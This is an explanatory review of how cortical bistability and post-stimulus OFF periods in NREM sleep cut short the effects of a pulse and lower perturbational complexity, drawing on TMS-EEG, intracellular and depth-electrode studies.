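# Cortical bistability and OFF periods as the cause of low perturbational complexity

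## Why a sleeping cortex answers a pulse with a single slow wave

Cortical bistability is the tendency of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, to fall silent together shortly after being activated. It appears in deep sleep, under several anesthetics and in some patients with severe brain injuries. Many physiologists think it explains why the cortex responds to stimulation with such a simple electrical signal in those conditions. This matters outside sleep research because a simple response is also one of the better available signs that a person is unconscious.

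Much of the human evidence comes from electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. Each electrode picks up the summed activity of very large numbers of neurons, each far too weak to register alone, so a large deflection means that many neurons are doing the same thing at once. Researchers also use EEG to divide sleep into stages. REM sleep, named for its rapid eye movements, is when vivid dreams are most common, and its EEG is low in voltage and fast, somewhat like that of wakefulness. The rest is NREM (non-REM) sleep, which deepens from a transitional stage 1 through stage 2 to stage N3 (split into stages 3 and 4 in older papers). In N3 the EEG consists largely of slow waves, which are large deflections below about 4 Hz.

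Recordings from inside single cells in animals show that cortical neurons alternate between an up state and a down state during NREM sleep. In the up state, the neuron's membrane is depolarized, with its voltage close to the threshold for firing, and the neuron fires much as it does in quiet wakefulness. In the down state, the membrane is hyperpolarized, further from that threshold, and the neuron is silent. Large populations of neurons switch almost together, which produces a slow wave visible on the scalp. An electrode outside the cells can detect that firing has stopped, although it cannot measure membrane voltage. Physiologists use the term OFF period for a stretch of roughly a tenth of a second or more in which most neurons in an area stop firing. According to *Slow waves, synaptic plasticity and information processing* (Massimini, Tononi and Huber, 2009), down states become more frequent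 and more synchronized across the cortex as sleep deepens, and the waves on the scalp grow.

### The experiments of 2005 and 2007

Spontaneous EEG shows what the cortex is doing, but it is a poor guide to what activity in one area can cause in another. To study that, researchers have to stimulate the cortex, which they can do with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). They hold a coil against the head, and a brief magnetic pulse passes through the skull and makes neurons in the cortex below it fire. TMS-EEG combines the pulse with a simultaneous EEG recording. The pulse bypasses the sense organs and the thalamus, through which most sensory signals reach the cortex, so blocked sensory signals cannot explain a missing response.

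In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Massimini, Ferrarelli, Huber and colleagues aimed the coil at the premotor cortex, a frontal area involved in preparing movements, and recorded the response on 60 channels as subjects drifted from wakefulness into deep NREM sleep. Masking noise and other precautions kept the subjects unaware of the pulses. In wakefulness, the first response appeared under the coil about 15 milliseconds after the pulse, and a sequence of waves then moved to connected areas several centimeters away. In NREM sleep, the first response was stronger, but it died out quickly and did not travel beyond the stimulated site.

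*Why Does Consciousness Fade in Early Sleep?* (Tononi and Massimini, 2008) reports that the waking response began with oscillations at 20–35 Hz for about 100 milliseconds and continued with slower ones, at 8–12 Hz, until about 300 milliseconds. As soon as subjects entered stage 1, the early part grew and the later fast waves shrank. In NREM sleep, the initial wave was slower and twice its waking size. A negative rebound followed between 80 and 140 milliseconds, and by 150 milliseconds all activity timed to the pulse had ceased. In one subject whose recordings Massimini, Tononi and Huber reproduce, the same stimulation produced the waking and sleeping responses only 15 minutes apart.

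So the sleeping cortex had become more responsive locally while losing effective connectivity, the causal influence that activity in one area has on activity in another. Robert Stickgold, a sleep researcher at Harvard, had a mixed reaction to the study overall, but he told HealthDay in *Brain Shifts During Sleep* that it had "plainly and elegantly demonstrated" this loss of connectivity.

The group's 2005 study used pulses at motor threshold, roughly the weakest pulse that makes a muscle twitch. In *Triggering sleep slow waves by transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2007), Massimini, Ferrarelli, Esser and colleagues used pulses above 130% of motor threshold, in blocks of 40 at a little under one per second. They found that with suitable settings, each pulse in NREM sleep triggered a full slow wave that began under the coil and spread over the cortex. These waves had the same shape as the sleeper's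 own, including the burst of 12–15 Hz activity (a sleep spindle) during the positive phase. Slow-wave activity rose as much as eightfold locally and doubled over the scalp as a whole. In stage 2, where the background EEG is comparatively calm, a train of pulses abruptly shifted the EEG to the pattern of deep sleep. The same stimulation in wakefulness never triggered a slow wave, but produced a long-range response that differed from area to area.

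The 2007 wave crossed most of the cortex instead of staying local, but it spread "like an oil spot", in Tononi and Massimini's phrase, with none of the specific sequence of the waking response. It is less clear why it spread so far. Tononi and Massimini point to the stimulation site, which they give as the median parietal cortex, an area with dense connections to many other areas and to thalamic nuclei that project widely. Massimini, Tononi and Huber emphasize pulse strength. In their text, they place the strong pulses over sensorimotor cortex, although one of their figures shows the parietal site. These accounts don't settle how much of the spread came from the site and how much from the strength.

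The experimenters were testing Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system whose parts affect one another (integration) and which has a large repertoire of possible states (information). The theory predicted that a pulse in dreamless sleep would produce either a merely local response or a broad, nonspecific one, and the experimenters observed both. This prediction was easy to meet because it covered two nearly opposite outcomes, but it did rule out a long-range, differentiated response during early NREM sleep, and none occurred. The physiological finding does not depend on the theory being right.

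### Why "shut down" and "disconnected" both fail

Cortical neurons remain active and excitable in NREM sleep. Metabolism falls, but mean firing rates stay close to those of quiet wakefulness. *State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain* (Destexhe, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) reviews recordings in which a standard pulse of current, injected into a single cortical neuron, evoked a similar number of spikes in slow-wave sleep and in wakefulness. The sleeping neuron starts from a lower voltage, but the waking one has a leakier membrane because of constant input from other cells, and the two effects roughly cancel. At the level of a whole area, the review describes high-frequency responses to music in human auditory cortex that are similar in the two states. Sleep mainly weakened the later responses, beyond the early auditory areas. *Enhanced cortical responsiveness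 during natural sleep in freely behaving mice* (2020) reports larger evoked responses in slow-wave sleep than in waking.

Blocked sensory input doesn't explain the change either, because sensory signals still reach the sleeping cortex and TMS stimulates the cortex directly. Some researchers have linked fast gamma rhythms to consciousness. Gamma activity is low in NREM sleep, but in some studies it is just as low in REM sleep, when people usually dream.

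The remaining possibility is that the connections between cortical areas fail. The axons are presumed to stay intact overnight, and the 2007 result is hard to reconcile with any account in which activity cannot get across, because a strong enough pulse produces activity that crosses most of the cortex. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, therefore ask why complexity collapses in sleep and anesthesia with "structural connections remaining equal". It is harder to dismiss the idea that the wiring is intact but the synapses transmit poorly. This may be part of the correct answer, since short-term weakening of synapses is one of the proposed causes of the silent OFF periods.

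The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Massimini and others introduced in 2013, measures how hard it is to compress the pattern of significant cortical activity that a pulse evokes, meaning which parts of the cortex responded and when. The score is low if a single patch responds briefly, as in the local response of 2005, or if the whole cortex does the same thing at once, as in the global wave of 2007, because both patterns have short descriptions. A high score requires many areas to respond to the pulse in different ways at different times. Scores are high in wakefulness, in REM sleep and under ketamine, an anesthetic that can leave people unresponsive but dreaming. They drop in NREM sleep and under other anesthetics such as propofol. Sarasso and colleagues compare such measures to the heart's ejection fraction, a rough but useful figure for what an organ can sustain.

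### The proposed chain

The group proposed that the slow wave itself cuts the response short. In NREM sleep, firing strengthens potassium currents that then push the neurons into a down state, so any local burst of activity, whether spontaneous or triggered by a pulse, soon ends in silence. They called this property bistability.

Physiologists use "cortical bistability" to mean the tendency of cortical neurons to fall silent after an initial activation, and the term has that sense here. In mathematics, a bistable system stays in whichever of its two states it is put in, like a light switch. In sleeping cortical neurons, both states end by themselves. The silence ends within a fraction of a second, and the firing that follows ends after about a second, by Tononi and Massimini's description.

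With the later measure added, the hypothesis has four steps:

1. The pulse makes the neurons beneath it fire, at least as strongly as in wakefulness.
2. That firing tips them into an OFF period, which appears in the EEG as a slow wave.
3. Firing then resumes, but its timing no longer depends on the pulse. The cortex is active again, yet the chain of effects that the pulse began has ended.
4. The evoked pattern is therefore short or stereotyped, and PCI is low.

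A weak pulse would silence only the stimulated area and a strong one most of the cortex, but the complexity score would be low either way. The cortex could also tend to fall silent after a pulse when its spontaneous EEG shows no sign of this. Tononi and Massimini report that pulses produced the stereotyped wave even during stretches of low-amplitude EEG, which is a reason to stimulate the cortex rather than only record its spontaneous activity. In *Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain* (2018), Rosanova, Fecchio, Casarotto and colleagues later extended the account to brain-injured patients who open their eyes but show no behavioral sign of consciousness.

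The two sleep experiments supported some of these steps better than others. They showed the strong initial response and the missing long-range pattern directly, but the OFF period was inferred from the resemblance between the wave on the human scalp and slow waves in cats, where electrodes inside the cells had recorded down states. The idea that this silence stops the spread began as a conjecture (Tononi and Massimini introduce it with "Perhaps"), and Massimini, Tononi and Huber left open a local increase in inhibition as an alternative. *Breakdown of effective connectivity during slow wave sleep* (Esser, Hill and Tononi, 2009) reproduced the reduced spread between areas in a simulation of thalamus and cortex with more than 30,000 spiking neurons, so known physiology can at least generate the effect. The mouse recordings complicate the second step, because the response to a stimulus was larger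 during spontaneous OFF periods than between them. Neurons in an OFF period can evidently still respond to new input, and a good account of how silence stops the spread has to allow for that.

Sleep and wakefulness also differ in neuromodulators, overall brain activity and readiness to act, and any of these might change the response for reasons unrelated to consciousness. Nieminen, Gosseries and colleagues (2016), in *Consciousness and cortical responsiveness*, therefore studied only NREM sleep. They stimulated the parietal cortex of six sleepers over 29 nights, woke them repeatedly and asked what had been going through their minds. In 78 of 187 usable awakenings (42%), the sleepers reported no experience. In the rest, they reported either a dream or a sense of having experienced something they could no longer recall, so people in NREM sleep are not always unconscious.

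In the last 30 seconds before the "nothing" reports, pulses evoked a larger negative deflection at around 200 milliseconds than they did before reports of experience. Phase-locking, the degree to which activity keeps the same timing after every pulse, was also briefer in the alpha band (8–13 Hz), lasting a median of 159 milliseconds, against 190 before reports of experience and 226 in wakefulness. Pulses given two minutes or more before the awakening showed no such difference, which suggests that the measure reflected the sleeper's state at the time. This is what the hypothesis predicts, and it removes the most obvious confounds. But the sample was only six people, the alpha band was the only one of four to show the phase-locking effect, and the size of the deflection correlated only weakly with the length of the dream report (r = 0.21). The OFF period was also inferred from scalp recordings,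 not observed directly.

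## Why cortical neurons fall silent after firing

The best-studied example of cortical neurons falling silent after they fire is the slow oscillation, in which neurons alternate between active up states and silent down states, usually at less than one cycle per second. It occurs in deep sleep and under several anesthetics. It needs no stimulus and continues in small pieces of cortex, where experimenters can change the chemistry while recording from inside the cells.

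Steriade, Núñez and Amzica (1993), in *A novel slow (< 1 Hz) oscillation of neocortical neurons in vivo*, gave the first detailed description of the slow oscillation in the cortex. They recorded from inside 254 neurons in the association, motor and visual areas of anesthetized cats. Their companion paper, *Intracellular analysis of relations between the slow (< 1 Hz) neocortical oscillation*, reports a rhythm of about 0.3 Hz. The neurons depolarized under a barrage of synaptic input and went quiet when that input stopped. The rhythm survived destruction of the thalamus and cuts through the fibers that join the two hemispheres, so the cortex seemed able to produce it alone. Neske (2016) reviews this work and later research in *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*.

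In 2000, two groups tested how little cortex the slow oscillation needs. Timofeev, Steriade and colleagues isolated slabs of cortex, about 10 by 6 millimeters, in anesthetized cats. The slabs fired brief bursts separated by silences of up to a minute. Activity in a whole isolated fold of cortex, 30 by 20 millimeters, came close to the normal slow oscillation. Sanchez-Vives and McCormick used slices of ferret visual and prefrontal cortex, which are usually quiet in a dish. They raised potassium in the bath from 2.5 to 3.5 millimolar, and lowered magnesium from 2 to 1 and calcium from 2 to 1.2. The lower magnesium and calcium levels are closer to those in a living brain, and together the changes make neurons somewhat more excitable. The slices then oscillated at about 0.3 Hz, with up and down states that looked much like those in an intact animal.

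### How firing starts and sustains itself

Most excitatory synapses on the cortex's excitatory neurons come from other cortical excitatory neurons. When enough of these neurons fire, they can keep one another firing, a process called recurrent excitation. Neske gives two reasons to think that this process sustains the up state. First, drugs that block the receptors for glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter, abolish up states in slices. Second, injecting current into a single neuron changes neither the length nor the rhythm of its up states, though it should if the neuron's own voltage-sensitive channels sustained them.

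Inhibitory neurons (interneurons) also fire during the up state and keep excitation from growing out of control. In ferret cortex, excitation and inhibition rise and fall together in a ratio of roughly one to one. Estimates from other animals range from ten times more inhibition in sleeping cats to ten times more excitation in anesthetized rats.

In *Cellular and Network Mechanisms of Slow Oscillatory Activity*, Compte, Sanchez-Vives and colleagues (2003) simulated a cortical slice with 1,024 pyramidal cells (the main excitatory type) and 256 interneurons. Each pyramidal cell had a potassium current that grew as the cell fired, a form of adaptation. When they replaced this current with a constant one, the network could either stay silent or keep firing over a range of current strengths, and a brief input could switch it from one state to the other. Weakening the excitatory synapses between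 pyramidal cells by 20% eliminated this bistability.

With adaptation held fixed, the simulated network is bistable in the mathematical sense: it has two stable states. When adaptation can vary, neither state lasts. Firing builds up the potassium current until recurrent excitation can no longer sustain the activity, and the whole network drops into silence. The current then decays until the network jumps back to firing. This connects the physiologists' use of "bistability" to the mathematical one, though Compte and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet demonstrated the two stable states in real cortex.

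### What ends the firing

According to the leading explanation, sodium and calcium enter a neuron when it fires action potentials, or spikes, and open certain potassium channels. Potassium is more concentrated inside the cell, so it flows out, and the loss of positive charge hyperpolarizes the membrane. Steriade's group suspected the calcium-dependent channels, which produce long hyperpolarizations after pyramidal cells fire. The slice experiments pointed to the sodium-dependent channels, and Compte and colleagues gave those the main role in their model. In a later simulation, *Sleep waves in a large‐scale corticothalamic model*, both kinds contribute, and blocking the calcium-dependent current lengthens the up state.

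Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch and colleagues (2025), in *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states*, also cite evidence that the faster neurons fire during an up state, the longer the following down state lasts. Any kind of fatigue would produce this pattern, so it isn't evidence for potassium in particular. But it suggests that a pulse that makes neurons fire faster should also silence them for longer.

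Excitatory synapses between cortical neurons also transmit less with repeated use, which is known as short-term synaptic depression, and this alone could make recurrent excitation fail. The main evidence came from input resistance, which measures how far a neuron's voltage moves when an experimenter injects a given current. Resistance falls as channels open, because open channels let the current leak away. Contreras and colleagues (1996) found in anesthetized cats that resistance was lowest at the start of the up state and then rose steadily. One would expect resistance to fall if opening potassium channels ended the up state, so they concluded that the synapses were weakening.

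Compte and colleagues showed why this inference is unsafe. Their model had no synaptic depression, yet resistance rose during the up state just as it had in the cats. The potassium current slowed the firing, and this closed far more synaptic channels than the number of potassium channels that had opened. Neske suggests a finer test. If potassium channels matter, resistance should dip slightly after synaptic input has ended but while those channels are still open, and measurements in slices are consistent with that. Neske also describes a model by Hill and Tononi in which removing the potassium currents nearly abolished the down state, whereas removing synaptic depression only made its onset less synchronous. I expect models to give different results depending on how strong each process is made, so I give this finding less weight than the measurements.

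Inhibition is the most disputed candidate. Interneurons release the transmitter GABA, which acts quickly through GABA-A receptors and slowly through GABA-B receptors. In slices, blocking GABA-A receptors shortens up states, probably because the pyramidal cells then fire harder and open more potassium channels. Blocking GABA-B receptors lengthens up states, so slow inhibition seems to help end them.

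Researchers reconsidered fast inhibition because neurons stop firing more synchronously than they start. Potassium currents and synaptic fatigue vary from cell to cell, so it is hard to see how they alone could stop a whole population so synchronously. Timofeev and colleagues looked for a burst of inhibition that might stop it. They recorded from pairs of neighboring neurons in cats, using a chloride-filled electrode in one cell so that fast inhibition depolarized it instead of hyperpolarizing it. Since neighbors share most of their inputs, the difference between the two voltages mainly reflected inhibition. The difference rose just before some up states ended, but only in 35% of the pairs, and in those pairs at only 10–19% of the endings. Neske calculates that this corresponds to 4–7% of cortical neurons and leaves open whether so few could be decisive.

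Neske concludes that potassium currents are probably the main cause of the silence, with GABA-B receptors adjusting the timing. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues list several overlapping mechanisms without ranking them, and *Mutual Interactions between Brain States and Alzheimer's Disease Pathology* describes the question as open.

These mechanisms are harder to apply to a magnetic pulse, because slow currents have less time to build up. A spontaneous up state lasts from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds, whereas the negative rebound in the human sleep experiments began about 80 milliseconds after the pulse. Weigenand, Schellenberger Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Characterization of K-Complexes and Slow Wave Activity in a Neural Mass Model*, showed that a short input can be enough in principle. Their simulated cortex had only a sodium-dependent potassium current for adaptation, and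 a strong 50-millisecond burst of input triggered one large wave. That wave resembled a K-complex, the big isolated wave of stage 2 sleep, whose negative peak typically comes about 550 milliseconds after a stimulus, much later than the rebound after a magnetic pulse. Slow inhibition, or potassium channels that are already partly open in sleep, may therefore contribute more to the silence after a pulse than to the silence in the spontaneous cycle.

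### What keeps the cells silent

Once most cells have stopped firing, each loses the excitation it was getting from the others, so the silence sustains itself for a while. The potassium channels also take time to close. During this period, the network is refractory. In slices, even strong stimulation just after an up state fails to start another. In Compte and colleagues' model, a current pulse that had launched a wave across the network failed to launch another when repeated right afterwards.

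A stimulus can make hyperpolarized neurons fire even when the network cannot spread that firing further, which may help explain why stimuli evoked larger responses during OFF periods in some mouse recordings. The silence may also be easier to interrupt late in an OFF period, once the potassium currents have decayed.

Some inhibitory cells stay active while most cortical neurons are silent. *Thalamic Drive of Cortical Parvalbumin-Positive Interneurons during Down States in Anesthetized Mice* reports that the thalamus excites one class of interneurons during down states, and it cites evidence that another class fires then too. Their activity may help prolong the silence.

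### When and where firing restarts

Physiologists have proposed two ways for firing to restart within the cortex, both partly dependent on chance. Synapses occasionally release a little transmitter even when no spike arrives. Timofeev and colleagues argued that enough of these tiny inputs sometimes coincide to make one neuron fire, and that its firing then spreads. In their slabs of cortex, such inputs became rarer for a second or two after each burst and then recovered. Compte and colleagues instead proposed that neurons that fire spontaneously restart the activity. When they blocked excitatory transmission in ferret slices, firing continued at 4 of 10 recording sites in layer 5, a deep layer of the cortex.

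*Spatial diversity of spontaneous activity in the cortex* cites studies of slices, rats and cats in which firing restarts in the deep layers, but contrasts them with some sleep recordings. The thalamus can also trigger the restart. Its cells often fire a burst a few tens of milliseconds before the cortex becomes active, and silencing them slows the oscillation.

If restarting depends on chance, its timing should vary, and vary most in small networks, where fewer cells can set it off. The slabs behaved this way. From the rate of the tiny inputs, Timofeev and colleagues calculated that bursts in a slab should come every 24 seconds on average, with a ratio of standard deviation to mean of 0.87. For an isolated fold, they calculated a mean interval of 4.9 seconds and a ratio of 0.47. For 100 square centimeters of cortex, the interval fell to about 2 seconds and the ratio to less than 0.3. Bursts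 in a large cortex are therefore much more regular than in a slab, though their timing still varies considerably.

Sanchez-Vives and colleagues describe a similar change within each silence, which begins as a highly synchronized, predictable event and becomes more random as it goes on. If a pulse causes a silence, the silence should therefore start at a consistent time after the pulse, but its end should vary more from trial to trial. One cycle of a 10 Hz rhythm lasts 100 milliseconds, so if firing resumes just 50 milliseconds later on one trial than on another, the two rhythms are in opposite phase.

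The evidence that firing restarts in a variable place is weaker than the evidence that it restarts at a variable time. In the model of Compte and colleagues, the most active part of the network usually fired first, but the starting point differed between simulations. In real tissue, up states can begin in different cells or travel in different directions, but Neske reports that they more often start in the same groups of neurons and recruit the rest in the same order. Luczak, Barthó and colleagues (2007), in *Sequential structure of neocortical spontaneous activity in vivo*, found such stereotyped sequences in living animals. A fixed order is compatible with a variable starting time, so any argument about lost timing should rest more on when firing restarts than on where.

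### Why the waking cortex keeps firing

During wakefulness, cells in the brainstem and the base of the forebrain supply the cortex with neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their other inputs. Two of these, acetylcholine and norepinephrine, suppress the potassium currents that follow firing. Acetylcholine also closes some of the potassium channels that are open at rest, which brings neurons closer to threshold. When Steriade and colleagues stimulated the brainstem nuclei that supply acetylcholine, the slow oscillation's alternation between up and down states stopped. Blocking muscarinic acetylcholine receptors prevented this effect.

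According to Weigenand and colleagues, acetylcholine in the cortex is lowest in slow-wave sleep and high in both wakefulness and REM sleep. Norepinephrine is highest in wakefulness and lowest in REM sleep. Since the cortex still gives a complex response to a pulse in REM sleep, high norepinephrine can't be essential for complex responses, and acetylcholine is the more likely candidate.

Closing potassium channels isn't enough to imitate waking. When Compte and colleagues reduced only the sodium-dependent potassium current, their network changed from slow oscillation to continuous firing, but its mean rate rose from 1 to 9 Hz, when it should have stayed about the same. When they also weakened the excitatory synapses, another known effect of acetylcholine, the rate rose only from 4.8 to 5.5 Hz. On this account, recurrent excitation and the fatigue that follows it are both stronger in the sleeping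 cortex than in the waking one. That would explain why a sleeper's first response to a pulse is larger but ends sooner.

### How a lesion can bring the silence back

An injury could also make neurons in an awake cortex fall silent after firing. The most direct way is by damaging the brainstem or the fibers that carry its neuromodulators. The potassium channels that these neuromodulators normally close during wakefulness would then stay available, even in a patient whose eyes are open.

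Cutting the white matter, which contains the long-range axons, removes excitatory input. The neurons in Timofeev's slabs rested at about −70 millivolts, compared with −62 in intact cortex, so they were further from firing. The slabs show that isolated cortex can oscillate, but the cats were already under an anesthetic that produces slow oscillations, so the experiment doesn't show that isolation would make a waking cortex oscillate. Brain lesions provide better evidence of that effect. Sanchez-Vives and colleagues cite studies in which slow waves appeared during wakefulness in the tissue around a lesion, where the cortex had lost some of its connections. They regard the slow oscillation as the cortex's default pattern, which it produces when other influences are missing.

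Loss of thalamic input is harder to interpret. It removes excitation, which should favor silence, but the thalamus also helps start each up state. When Timofeev's group inactivated parts of the thalamus in anesthetized cats, the slow oscillation in the connected cortex slowed, and in some recordings it almost vanished. Its frequency recovered within 30 hours, apparently because the remaining excitatory connections grew stronger. This recovery explains why Steriade's group, who recorded two days after destroying the thalamus, saw no effect. An injured cortex may therefore behave differently in the first hours after the injury than days later.

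A shift toward inhibition could have a similar effect, since slow inhibition shortens up states in slices, but this explanation has less support. When Compte and colleagues strengthened inhibition by 10% in their model, the oscillation became more irregular, but the silence did not clearly deepen.

### Detecting the silence from outside the cell

Researchers can almost never record from inside neurons in a living person, and a slow wave alone doesn't prove that the neurons have stopped firing. A drop in power above about 20 Hz is stronger evidence, because spikes and dense synaptic input produce rapid voltage fluctuations that should diminish when a population goes silent.

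Recordings from anesthetized rats fit this expectation. *Dynamic Interaction of Spindles and Gamma Activity during Cortical Slow Oscillations* reports that activity at 30–70 Hz was weakest in the phase of the slow oscillation that corresponds to the down state. *Dorsal vs. ventral differences in fast Up-state-associated oscillations* describes the same pattern in the medial prefrontal cortex. However, the experimenters in the second study did not record inside cells and identified the down state from the shape of the slow wave, so their result links fast activity more directly to the wave than to neuronal silence.

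A proper validation requires recording the cells and the field around them at the same time. In 2007, Mukovski, Volgushev and colleagues did this in cats and found that field power at 20–100 Hz was higher when the neurons were active than when they were silent, reliably enough to time individual silences from the field alone. In 2009, Cash and colleagues used electrodes implanted in patients with epilepsy and found that neuronal firing and broadband power fell together during K-complexes. They concluded that a K-complex is an isolated down state.

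High-frequency suppression is therefore a reasonable sign that firing has dropped, but it doesn't show whether a potassium current or inhibition caused the drop, or whether firing stopped completely or only fell sharply. It is easier to measure inside the skull than on the scalp, where muscle activity adds high-frequency signals.

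## How a silent period erases the effect of a pulse in human sleep

A drop in high-frequency power after a pulse suggests that neurons near the electrode stopped firing. It can't show whether the pulse still has any influence once they start again, and the hypothesis depends on that influence ending. Researchers therefore need a measure that falls when the influence ends, even if the cortex is as active as before, and the main human studies use phase-locking.

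### Measuring how long a pulse has an effect

An experimenter gives the same pulse N times and records the voltage after each one. The experimenter then filters each recording to keep the frequencies of interest and uses the Hilbert transform to calculate the filtered signal's amplitude and phase at every instant. The phase is the signal's position within its cycle, expressed as an angle that is 0 at a peak and π at a trough.

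Now represent each trial by an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase. The phase-locking factor (PLF) is the length of the average arrow:

PLF(t) = |(1/N) Σ exp(iφₖ(t))|

Here φₖ(t) is the phase on trial k at time t after the pulse, exp(iφ) is the arrow written as a complex number, and the sum runs over all N trials. The PLF is 1 if the phase is identical on every trial, and 0 if half the trials are at a peak and half at a trough, because the arrows cancel.

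Phases unrelated to the pulse tend to cancel, but rarely completely in a small sample. Chance alone produces an average PLF of about √(π/4N), which is 0.16 for 30 trials. Chance values follow a Rayleigh distribution, and with 30 trials they exceed 0.32 only about 5% of the time, so a PLF above 0.32 is reasonable evidence that the pulse is still affecting the timing of the activity.

Because every arrow has the same length, the PLF does not depend directly on how strong the activity is. Suppose each of 30 trials contains a 10 Hz oscillation with an amplitude of 20 microvolts. If its phase is unrelated to the pulse, averaging the trials leaves an amplitude of only about 3 microvolts, even though the power in each trial is unchanged. High power with low phase-locking means that the cells are active but the timing of their activity no longer depends on when the pulse came.

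Small variations in timing can reduce the PLF to chance. If activity restarts after a silence with a normally distributed scatter of σ seconds, the expected PLF at frequency f is exp(−(2πfσ)²/2). At 10 Hz, a scatter of 10 milliseconds gives a PLF of 0.82, while 25 milliseconds gives 0.29, which is below the threshold for 30 trials. At 1 Hz, a scatter of 25 milliseconds still gives 0.99. Fast activity can therefore lose its phase locking while a slow wave in the same recording keeps nearly all of it.

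### Pulses delivered inside the brain

*Bistability breaks-off deterministic responses to intracortical stimulation during non-REM sleep* (Pigorini, Sarasso and colleagues, 2015) used this measure in eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted thin electrodes deep in the patients' brains to find where the seizures began. Each electrode had up to 18 contacts, spaced 2 millimeters apart. The researchers passed 30 brief pulses of 5 milliamperes between two neighboring contacts, one to five seconds apart, and recorded from the other contacts (up to 189 per patient). They did this once while the patient was awake in the evening and once during N3 sleep.

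Epileptic tissue can respond abnormally, so the researchers left out contacts that were in the seizure zone or in visibly abnormal tissue, or that recorded epileptic discharges. They also rejected stimulation sites where pulses caused twitches or sensations. To check that the pulses had not lightened the patient's sleep, they compared the scalp EEG in the 40 seconds before and after each series.

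The pulses reached about as many contacts in sleep as in wakefulness. With a lenient criterion for a response (2 standard deviations above baseline), nearly all contacts responded, and with a strict one (14 standard deviations), about half did. The proportion tended to be slightly lower in sleep, but the difference was not significant at any criterion. This is evidence that the connections still work in N3, and it is more direct than the scalp evidence because the electrodes were in the tissue that received the signal.

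The shape of the response changed much more. In wakefulness, a pulse evoked a series of waves that lasted until about 500 milliseconds after the pulse. In sleep, it evoked a sharp peak at 10–50 milliseconds, a large rebound of opposite polarity that peaked at around 200 milliseconds, and then a smoother deflection of the original polarity. This sequence closely resembled the patients' spontaneous slow waves.

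The high-frequency recordings plausibly explain those three parts. During the sharp peak, power rose over a broad range of frequencies. During the rebound, power above 20 Hz fell below baseline, which Pigorini and colleagues interpreted as an OFF period. In the last part, power between 8 and 100 Hz recovered to about its waking level. In wakefulness, most contacts showed no suppression of power above 20 Hz.

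Phase-locking in the 8–100 Hz range lasted until about 200 milliseconds in sleep and about 500 milliseconds in wakefulness, a difference that was significant in each patient and across the group. In sleep, phase-locking did not return when power recovered.

### What the loss of locking means

Phase-locking would fall during an OFF period even if the pulse still had an effect, because phase is hard to measure when there is little signal. Pigorini and colleagues therefore checked power in the same frequency range. Their argument depends on the period after the silence, when there was plenty of activity to measure but its phase still had no detectable relation to the pulse.

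Phase-locking ended earlier at contacts where high-frequency suppression peaked earlier. This correlation, measured within each patient across the half of the contacts with the strongest slow waves, was significant in all eight. Larger slow waves also came with deeper suppression, as expected if stronger firing opened more potassium channels.

The correlation in time supports the hypothesis but does not prove that the silence caused the loss of phase-locking. Contacts differ in their distance from the stimulated site, for example, and every part of the response might come later at a distant contact. A stronger test, though hard to do in a sleeping person, would prevent the silence without changing the pulse or the connections, and check whether phase-locking persisted.

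After the down state, the pulse still determines roughly when the rest of the slow wave occurs, including the return of activity at its end. This last, slow part of the sleep response shows up clearly in the average over 30 trials, so its timing must be fairly consistent. Pigorini and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the causal effects of the input are "obliterated" after the down state. The faster activity does lose its consistent timing, and that is where one would expect to find the more detailed effects of the pulse.

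The loss of phase-locking in sleep depended on frequency. In the gamma range (above 30 Hz), phase-locking lasted only about 70 milliseconds in both states. In the alpha and beta ranges (8–13 and 13–30 Hz), it lasted about 500 milliseconds in wakefulness but less in sleep. Pigorini and colleagues connect this with recordings from monkey visual cortex, in which gamma activity mainly carried signals forward from early visual areas and alpha activity carried signals back to them. On this interpretation, the first signal still goes out in sleep, but the areas that receive it fall silent before they can send much back. Returning signals could also explain why a few contacts next to the stimulated site stayed phase-locked in wakefulness despite falling silent.

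The silent period may therefore contribute to unconsciousness. Pigorini and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that people consciously perceive a stimulus only if the cortical activity it causes remains stable for hundreds of milliseconds. In their patients, OFF periods began as early as 100 milliseconds after the pulse. They also relate the result to effective information, a measure of how specifically causes and effects determine one another. However, they could not wake the patients to ask about their experiences. They chose N3 early in the night because people awakened from it often report no experience.

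### Why evoked silence matters more than spontaneous silence

Pigorini and colleagues argue that the spontaneous silences of NREM sleep are probably not enough to explain why messages between cortical areas get lost. Intracellular recordings in cats show that neurons can spend most of deep NREM sleep in the up state, with only occasional interruptions. In people, most slow waves are local, and some areas stay active for long stretches while others show slow waves. The active periods also resemble wakefulness in their mix of frequencies and degree of synchrony.

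Because the input itself brings on evoked silence, any input strong enough to make an area fire vigorously would also cut short its own effects, however rarely the area falls silent by itself. If the area were instead silent for a fifth of the time, at moments unrelated to its input, four out of five signals would arrive while it was active and could in principle have their normal effects.

The depth recordings support this distinction. Pulses triggered slow waves and OFF periods even when the local signal just before the pulse had a low amplitude and resembled wakefulness. The suppression also appeared regardless of the interval between pulses. Under general anesthesia, where spontaneous down states can be long and frequent, Pigorini and colleagues think these down states may be enough to fragment the network.

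An electrical pulse is much more abrupt than anything one cortical area normally sends another. Ordinary signals may often be too weak to trigger a silence, which would help explain how a sleeping brain can still process some sounds and support memory. Pigorini and colleagues accordingly describe the impairment in NREM sleep as relative and graded. Their data show how the cortex responds to a strong input, but it is less certain how many of the cortex's own signals also end in a silence.

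### Do the cells really stop firing?

The patients' electrodes measured the summed activity of many cells, so Pigorini and colleagues could not observe neurons falling silent. Destexhe and colleagues reproduce direct evidence from a cat in slow-wave sleep, recorded from inside a neuron in its visual cortex. An electrical shock to the matching area in the other hemisphere sent the neuron into a down state, then its voltage recovered and it fired again. This single cell followed the proposed sequence in response to input that arrived through the cortex's own long-range fibers.

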